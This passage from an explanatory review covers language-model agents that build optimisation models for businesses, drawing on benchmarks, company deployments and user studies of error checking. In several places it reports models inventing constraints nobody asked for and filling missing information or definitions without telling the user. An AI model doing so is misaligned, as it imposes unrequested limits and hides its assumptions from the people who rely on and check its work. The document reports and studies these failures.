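For at least some models, later questions were more likely to resolve a concrete problem. Between 10.6% and 37.0% of questions asked before any solver code existed did so. The share was about 56% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when it had only part of a plan, and 71% for Hy4 preview when it had a complete plan that hadn't yet passed its own checks.

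Agents should still ask questions early, and ask again when a draft plan looks wrong, as human analysts do. An early question about a warehouse's opening hours may prevent an error, but it doesn't count as resolving one, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The late questions are also few, and agents probably asked them because they had already found a specific problem.

Agents also tend to leave investigations unfinished. OR experts read the records of the agents' work and looked for important uncertainties that an experiment could have settled, such as why a plan had unexpectedly become infeasible. They then checked whether the agent had proposed a testable explanation, run an experiment, interpreted the result and changed something because of it. Grok 4.6 completed all four steps in 45% of cases and Muse Spark 1.3 in 24%, with the other models in between. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to propose a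 testable explanation in 41% of cases.

### Where the errors began

The experts also traced each confirmed error to the point where it began. Wang and colleagues highlight different weaknesses in different models.

| Language model | Type of error | Share of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Constraints that don't involve changes over time | 42.7% |
| Hy4 preview | State transitions, such as stock carried into the next hour | 28.7% |
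| GLM-5.3-Flash | State transitions | 25.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | Objectives and uncertainty together | 69.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Objectives and uncertainty together | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Implementation and delivery | 33.3% |
| Hy3 | Implementation and delivery | 33.1% |

Implementation errors were the largest category for only two of the eleven models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3. Better programming alone would not fix the main problem for most of the others. The shares show how each model's errors divide among the categories, not how often it makes them. Grok 4.6 had the fewest infeasible plans, even though its errors were mainly in objectives and uncertainty.

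The choice of tasks probably affects this profile. Six of the bicycle tasks differ mainly in how the plan should treat uncertain demand, for example by minimising the average or worst-case cost. A feasible plan doesn't prove that the program treated demand correctly, so experts also read the code for these tasks.

One of the six tasks asks for the lowest average cost over four possible patterns of demand. The cost of moving the bicycles, C, is the same in all four, but the losses L from empty or overfull stations differ. The correct objective and a tempting wrong one are:

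```
correct:  C + (L1 + L2 + L3 + L4) / 4
wrong:    (C + L1 + L2 + L3 + L4) / 4
```

The wrong version counts only a quarter of the moving cost, so the solver will move too many bicycles. Because every move is allowed, the plan can still pass all the feasibility checks.

### Two related benchmarks

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also has agents deliver finished plans, which hidden programs check. Its 107 tasks come mainly from research papers and IndustryOR, with some from operational settings and public data. The agent gets all the information it needs in a brief and several data files. Some tasks add scripted events, such as a change that forces the agent to replan, but the agent has no client to question.

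An agent has 45 minutes to work on a task, and its program then has five minutes to find a plan. To pass, the plan must be feasible and have a quality score above 0.4. This score differs from the one in OR-License. Where a limit on the best possible value is known, it is

q = ½ × (1 + g / W)

kept between 0 and 1. Here g is the plan's improvement over a reference solution, and W is the distance from the reference to the limit. A plan equal to the reference scores 0.5. If the workshop's reference plan earns 1,280 and the limit is 1,300, a plan must earn more than 1,276 to pass. A plan worth 1,270 would fail, although OR-License would give it a quality of 99%.

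GPT-5.4 with Codex did best of the 14 agents, each of which paired a model with a coding tool. It passed 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. About 57% of its plans were feasible, so many of its failures were plans that followed the rules but weren't good enough. Across all the agents, 54.8% of failures began with a modelling error, such as a missing operating rule.

Results varied a lot between attempts. Over three runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once, but only one of them every time. General guidance written by operations research experts raised GPT-5.4's feasibility on hard tasks from 24% to 35%, but its pass rate only from 17.7% to 21.5%.

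These pass rates are much lower than the scores in OR-License, but that doesn't show whether paid projects are easier or harder than research problems. The tests on client projects used older language models and shorter time limits, and a slightly worse plan can score zero.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OR-Space*, instead test three parts of the work separately. They turned 100 IndustryOR problems into folders of business documents and data files, with one task of each kind per problem:

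- **Build:** write the formulation from the documents and data.
- **Revise:** update it when the requirements change, with the old code available.
- **Explain:** answer questions about the solution, such as which constraint is holding it back.

Building and revising are scored by objective-value match with a tolerance of 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 20 models on both, with 72% on building and 81% on revising. GPT-5.4 gave the best explanations, scoring 86.5 out of 100. Models that were good at one part weren't always good at another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash revised 66% of the formulations correctly but scored only 13.8 for its explanations.

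Finding information in separate files was part of the difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues put everything into one long prompt, the average solve rate across six models rose by 8.2 percentage points on the building tasks and 12.2 points on the revisions.

In 11 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28 failures on the building tasks, the model used the wrong data or misinterpreted a figure. Eight involved invented constraints, and only six were ordinary modelling mistakes. These failures are some of the clearest evidence that invented constraints are a real problem, though they come from one model and a small number of cases.

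One failure concerns a two-year plan for training fighter pilots. The air force has 10 jets in the first year and 15 in the second, and each jet can train five pilots a year, so the reference answer is 5 × (10 + 15) = 125 pilots. Gemini's program maximised the number of combat jets instead and returned 25. The data also give a training duration of two years. If each pilot needs that long, those who start in the second year won't finish in time, so the reference answer depends on how one interprets the training duration.

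### Company deployments

Companies have reported savings from language models in planning, but these systems do a narrower job than the agents in OR-License. JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, uses one to analyse sales and stock and to draft plans. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system cut weekly analysis time by about 40% and raised the stock fulfilment rate by 2–3%. The share of plans within 5% of the actual result rose by 22%. The system writes database queries and analysis code rather than optimisation models, and the paper gives no error rate for that code.

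Microsoft's deployment comes closer to optimisation, and its developers report errors as well as savings. The company uses a solver to decide which servers to send to which data centres and when. Planners who asked why the solver had chosen a date, or what a different date would cost, often used to wait days for an engineer. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4 turns the planner's question into a small change to the existing formulation. The solver then runs again, and the planner gets an answer within minutes.

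In the workshop example, the manager might ask what it would cost to guarantee 12 shelves. The language model would only need to add the constraint s ≥ 12 to a formulation that people had already checked, and the answer would be 40.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the system cuts the time planners spend investigating these decisions by about 23%. Its answers are right around 90% of the time. Planners use the changed plan only for comparison, which limits the damage from errors, but they could still act on a wrong figure. Microsoft began with the most common questions and is gradually adding others.

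They are more cautious about having a language model write the whole formulation. In their experience, it could model simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and they had no suitable tools for checking a complete formulation. That was in 2025, and the agents in OR-License are much more capable than GPT-4. But those agents had hidden checks written by experts who already knew the client's rules, and a company starting a new project would have to write its own checks.

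## Does automation bring the model closer to what the business wants?

A formulation can match its description exactly and still produce a plan the business doesn't want. The important gap is between the decisions the formulation ranks best and those the client would endorse on reflection. For example, the workshop's formulation without the showroom minimum has no such gap when a shelf earns 40, but has one when a shelf earns 25. A company that wants to reuse a formulation therefore has to consider next month's prices as well as today's.

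The definition includes reflection because people often learn what they want by looking at proposals. In *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), ten people scheduled meetings through a chat system, MeetMate. One said throughout the session that they preferred the first time when everyone was free. But at the end, they said they wouldn't take a late-afternoon slot on a day that had started at 7 am, and that they avoid filling their whole calendar. An accurate formulation of their original rule would still have produced a meeting they didn't want.

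### What the company would do otherwise

Whether automation brings the model closer to what the business wants depends on what it replaces. The company might otherwise hire an expert analyst, have someone plan by hand, or carry on without a model. Suppose a shelf earns 25 and the automated formulation omits the showroom minimum.

| Who or what decides | Desks | Shelves | Earnings | Showroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
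| Expert analyst | 17 | 6 | 1,170 | Supplied |
| Careful planner working by hand | 16 | 8 | 1,160 | Supplied |
| Habit, with no model | 10 | 10 | 850 | Supplied |
| Faulty automated formulation | 20 | 0 | 1,200 | Empty |

The automated plan has the highest earnings but is the only one that breaks a rule. If the manager notices the empty showroom, adds the minimum and solves again, he gets the analyst's plan at almost no cost. If he doesn't notice, he might have been better off with the planner, or even with following habit if an empty showroom loses enough sales.

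The analyst is the hardest of the three to beat and the most expensive. An analyst can also advise against building a model. One consultant interviewed for *It Was a Magical Box* said clients sometimes bring a supposed optimisation problem when they only need to change a business process. A system that writes a formulation on request may never suggest such a change instead.

Planning by hand leaves plenty of room for improvement. In *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation*, Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) asked 28 employees of Terranova, which makes software for utilities, to improve schedules for field workers. They got 54% of answers right by hand and 74% with a tool that suggested and explained changes. The median time per question was 368 seconds by hand and 71 with the tool. The tool didn't use a language model, but the comparison is still useful. It probably makes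 the tool look better than it is, because the tool's own checks determined which schedules were correct. The questions also stated every rule, so participants couldn't benefit from knowing unwritten ones, which is an experienced planner's main advantage.

### The case that automation narrows the gap

Supporters of automation can argue that more people will have an explicit model, that the model is easy to revise, and that the system can list its assumptions and prompt users to clarify anything unclear. Some of these claims are better supported than others.

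Access has clearly improved, since anyone can now describe a planning problem to a chatbot, but the user may get a plan without an optimisation model. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin had language models help simulated clients choose start times for ten San Francisco schools. With three possible times per school, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. A general-purpose chatbot running on GPT-4.1 often tried schedules one by one without writing an optimisation model. GPT-5 searched more systematically but still didn't optimise. Without a model, the client has no list of constraints to check. Newer language models may be more likely to use a solver.

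The same study gives the best evidence for conversation. Each of the 436 simulated clients had a hidden utility function U, which combined three things: their own school's start time, the largest number of students starting at once (a stand-in for bus costs), and the average change from the current timetable. The score for a schedule s was

score = U(s) / U*

where U* is the highest utility any schedule could give that client. A score of 1 means there is no gap. The table shows the results for the best of the four systems in the study, using GPT-4.1.

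| What the client could do | Average score | Found a best schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Make one request | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Make one request, with instructions to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
| Hold a conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

Drossman and his co-authors conclude that the clients discovered their preferences by talking. That seems too strong, because each simulated client's prompt already contained a table of its preferences and instructions to express them as a person would. The clients may just have needed several messages to convey them all. MeetMate's real users are better evidence of discovery, although there were only ten.

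Unlike a real client, such as a school principal, the simulated clients could also check each schedule with a tool that told them whether it was the best possible, and the score counted the best schedule from the whole conversation. Some clients were told which of their goals a schedule had missed. Among clients who spoke vaguely and could learn only whether a schedule was the best, success fell to 44.0%.

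The researchers had already written the basic formulation for the language model, along with four tools for changing it, for example by fixing a school's start time or limiting the average disruption. The general-purpose chatbot, which had neither, found an optimal schedule in 31.4% of conversations using GPT-4.1 and 44.7% using GPT-5. The version with the tools did so in 65.1% and 63.3%, respectively. Much of the success therefore depended on modelling that experts had done beforehand.

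The computing needed for revisions is cheap. All 3,488 conversations in the study cost 800 dollars, or about 23 cents each, including the simulated client's side. An analyst might need another meeting to make the same change. The client's patience limits revision more than the computing cost does. One MeetMate user complained about having to write the same preference four different ways, and others found exchanging messages inefficient.

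People seem to like having the assumptions in a list. *VeriPlan* (2025) tested a planning system that turns a request into plain-language rules, which the user can correct before a program checks the plan against them. Twelve people used it for tasks such as cooking a dinner with several dishes. When the researchers removed the step for reviewing the rules, participants rated the plans lower and found the system less useful. Five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct them. Some participants said the list helped them check whether they had forgotten anything. But the ratings don't measure how many wrong or missing rules people found.

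Language models can recover many missing facts by asking questions, but the interview experiments found that they also fill some gaps without saying so. Asking helps only when the language model detects that information is missing.

### The case that automation widens the gap

The opposing argument starts with the fact that the client cannot read the mathematics. An analyst who writes "at most" instead of "at least" may catch the mistake on review, but a manager working alone with a language model probably won't. MeetMate made this kind of mistake with a real user, reversing the inequality when a participant asked for a meeting within 24 hours. The participant saw the odd result and assumed that the system was counting the 24 hours from a different moment. Lawless and colleagues recorded 14 language model errors during the sessions, and in every case the participants had too little information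 to work out what had gone wrong.

Translating formal rules into English may not be enough for people to check them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can judge formal rules for a robot team playing capture the flag. The 62 participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could follow the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. An English version of the rules didn't help significantly.

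Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules were sound, but the reverse was true when the rules still allowed a losing plan. A formulation with a dropped constraint has the same kind of fault, because it allows plans it should exclude. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. The rules used temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time and is probably harder to follow than a list of limits on hours and boards. Even so, the study is a reason not to treat a client's approval as proof that the rules are complete.

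A language model can add default definitions to the formulation without telling the user. MeetMate encoded "in the afternoon" as a meeting that ends after noon, while the user expected it to start after 1 pm. Both definitions are reasonable, so rereading the request wouldn't reveal the difference. A company's planning problem may contain dozens of such words, including "urgent", "available" and "full".

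A plausible answer can also stop people from looking further. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people worked with a language model on plans made of linked steps. They often checked intermediate results at first, but checked less in the second half of the session as they got tired and hurried to finish. Their trust rose, though the size of the increase is uncertain because they rated their trust in language models before the task (3.62 out of 7) and their trust in this system later (5.54). It's worrying that they checked less as they grew more comfortable. Similarly, on one question in the Terranova study, the tool recommended a schedule that wasn't the best, and everyone who used the tool gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards.

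Finally, automation can skip the questioning that happens when several people build a model together. Li and colleagues describe the usual chain, in which a stakeholder explains the task, specialists in the field interpret it, operations research experts write the mathematics, and modellers write the code. Each of these people can object that something doesn't make sense. They can also misunderstand one another, so a shorter chain has advantages too. But it leaves fewer independent accounts of the problem, such as those an analyst gets by visiting both the sales office and the warehouse. In an experiment by She and colleagues, GPT-5.1 received one, two or three faulty descriptions of the same problem and had to reconcile them before solving it. Its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer descriptions.

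### What a solver does with a missing rule

A solver may also make missing rules especially dangerous. Suppose a model omits one real rule. The solver returns the best plan that meets the remaining rules. If that plan is worth more than every plan that meets all the rules, it must break the missing one. A planner who doesn't know the rule might still happen to follow it, even when breaking it would give a better plan.

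Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give a small example. A manufacturer makes motors (x) and machines (y), and each machine needs one motor. The formulation leaves out that rule:

```
maximise     2x + 5y
subject to   2x + 3y ≤ 10    (production capacity)
             x + y ≤ 4       (handling)
             x, y ≥ 0
             x and y whole numbers
```

The solver returns a plan for three machines and no motors, worth 15. When the missing rule, x ≥ y, is added, the best plan is two of each, worth 14. Omitting the rule raises the objective by only 1, but the manufacturer can't complete a single machine unless it already has motors in stock.

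The argument fails when breaking the missing rule wouldn't improve the objective. For example, a missing limit on overtime does no harm if overtime costs more than it earns. Another constraint may also rule out the forbidden plans. When Zhang and colleagues deleted constraints, the optimal value stayed the same more than half the time. In those cases, at least one optimal plan still followed the deleted rule, though the solver could return an equally good plan that broke it.

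In an integer program, a missing constraint can matter even when the correct plan more than meets it, whereas in a linear program it matters only when the correct plan meets it exactly. When a shelf earns 25, for example, the workshop's showroom constraint has slack, but dropping it removes every shelf from the plan. An analyst therefore can't dismiss a constraint as unimportant just because this week's plan more than meets it.

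The argument also doesn't apply to invented constraints, because they don't lead the solver to break a real rule. It isn't specific to language models either, since an expert's formulation with the same rule missing would give the same bad plan. Automation makes things worse only if it leads to more missing rules, or if fewer people look for them.

### Whether users notice a wrong formulation

No controlled experiment appears to have given business users a mixture of correct and faulty optimisation models and counted how many faults they found. The capture-the-flag study uses a similar method but a different kind of rule, and MeetMate's errors arose by accident.

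Such an experiment would be quite easy to design. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies how much people rely on AI-written plans for writing tasks. The researchers planted faults in the plans, including missing steps and unnecessary ones, and one version also included questions about the assumptions behind each step. A similar study could give managers formulations with some constraints missing and others invented, and test whether a list of assumptions helps them find the faults.

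Most research on helping non-experts has focused on explaining existing models. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about optimisation models written by experts. With OpenAI's o3, the system answered 88.9% of 172 test questions correctly, but only 78.4% of "why not" questions, such as why a plan doesn't use a certain supplier. To answer a "why not" question, it adds a constraint that forces the alternative, solves the problem again and compares the results. The test didn't measure whether a non-expert, such as a logistics coordinator, would understand the answers.

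A correct explanation can also make a wrong formulation more convincing. Suppose shelves earn 25, the formulation leaves out the showroom minimum, and the manager asks why the plan doesn't include at least five shelves. The system adds that requirement, gets a plan of 17 desks and 6 shelves, and reports that earnings would fall by 30, which is correct for the formulation it was given. A manager who remembers the showroom will realise that a rule is missing, but a new manager may conclude that the showroom shelves are a waste of money.

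Explanations don't always improve understanding either. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) compared people who saw explanations of a household's appliance schedule with people who didn't. The group with explanations found the schedule slightly easier to understand in both scenarios, by 0.36 and 0.25 points out of 7, but neither difference was statistically significant. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), explanations increased trust in an optimisation system whether they used pictures, rules or ordinary language. More trust is helpful if the formulation is right, but it could make people less likely to question a wrong one.

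The evidence about visible errors is more encouraging. In *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023), eight inexperienced and seven experienced users worked with an early version of OptiChat on models that had no feasible plan. Both groups found it effective for understanding the models and simplifying the repairs. But they already knew that something was wrong because the solver had found no plan, whereas a missing showroom rule would not stop the solver from finding one.

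### How each side can reply

Supporters of automation can reply that a solver's bad plans help people find missing rules. A manager who wouldn't think to mention that machines need motors will object to a plan with three machines and no motors. Planners often correct a plan without working out what is wrong with the model, and software can use their corrections to repair it. In Bouscary and colleagues' system, TACIT, a language model suggests missing rules, and the system uses optimisation to test them against past corrections. TACIT recovered a formulation equivalent to the correct one in 30 of 38 faulty cases, compared with 23 for the best alternative method.

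A single correction is rarely enough, though. If the manufacturer changes the plan to two motors and two machines, the missing rule could be that each machine needs a motor, or that the factory can make at most two machines. Both rules give the same plan today but would give different plans if the factory expanded. TACIT uses several corrections and the language model's general knowledge to choose between such explanations. Its method assumes that the corrected plans are the best possible under the real rules, but real planners often stop when a plan is good enough. Some of the experiments relax this assumption.

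The sceptics' best answer is that nobody corrects a plan that looks fine. The workshop could use a model without the showroom rule for months while shelves earn 40, and the manager would have nothing to correct. By the time the price falls, he may have stopped checking. The people who gain most from easier access are also the least able to inspect the models they receive. Udell, who helped develop OptiMUS, lists ways for non-experts to oversee a model, such as visualisations and simple checks on made-up data, as work still to be done.

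Supporters can respond that this compares automation with an analyst most small businesses will never hire. For a workshop that makes ten of everything out of habit, a formulation with one missing rule could still be an improvement, provided someone who knows the business checks each plan before using it. A planner can still apply her unwritten knowledge when she reviews a solver's first draft. This reply is weaker for a company that already has a good planner, especially if it intends to replace her, because it would lose her knowledge too.

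Experts can also protect important rules without building every model themselves. In the school study, the system that left a school without a start time was writing its own code. The version with the four tools couldn't leave one out, because none of the tools could remove the rule requiring it. Sceptics can accept this solution and still object that someone has to know which rules need protecting before the client starts the conversation. For a new problem, that again means an analyst asking questions.
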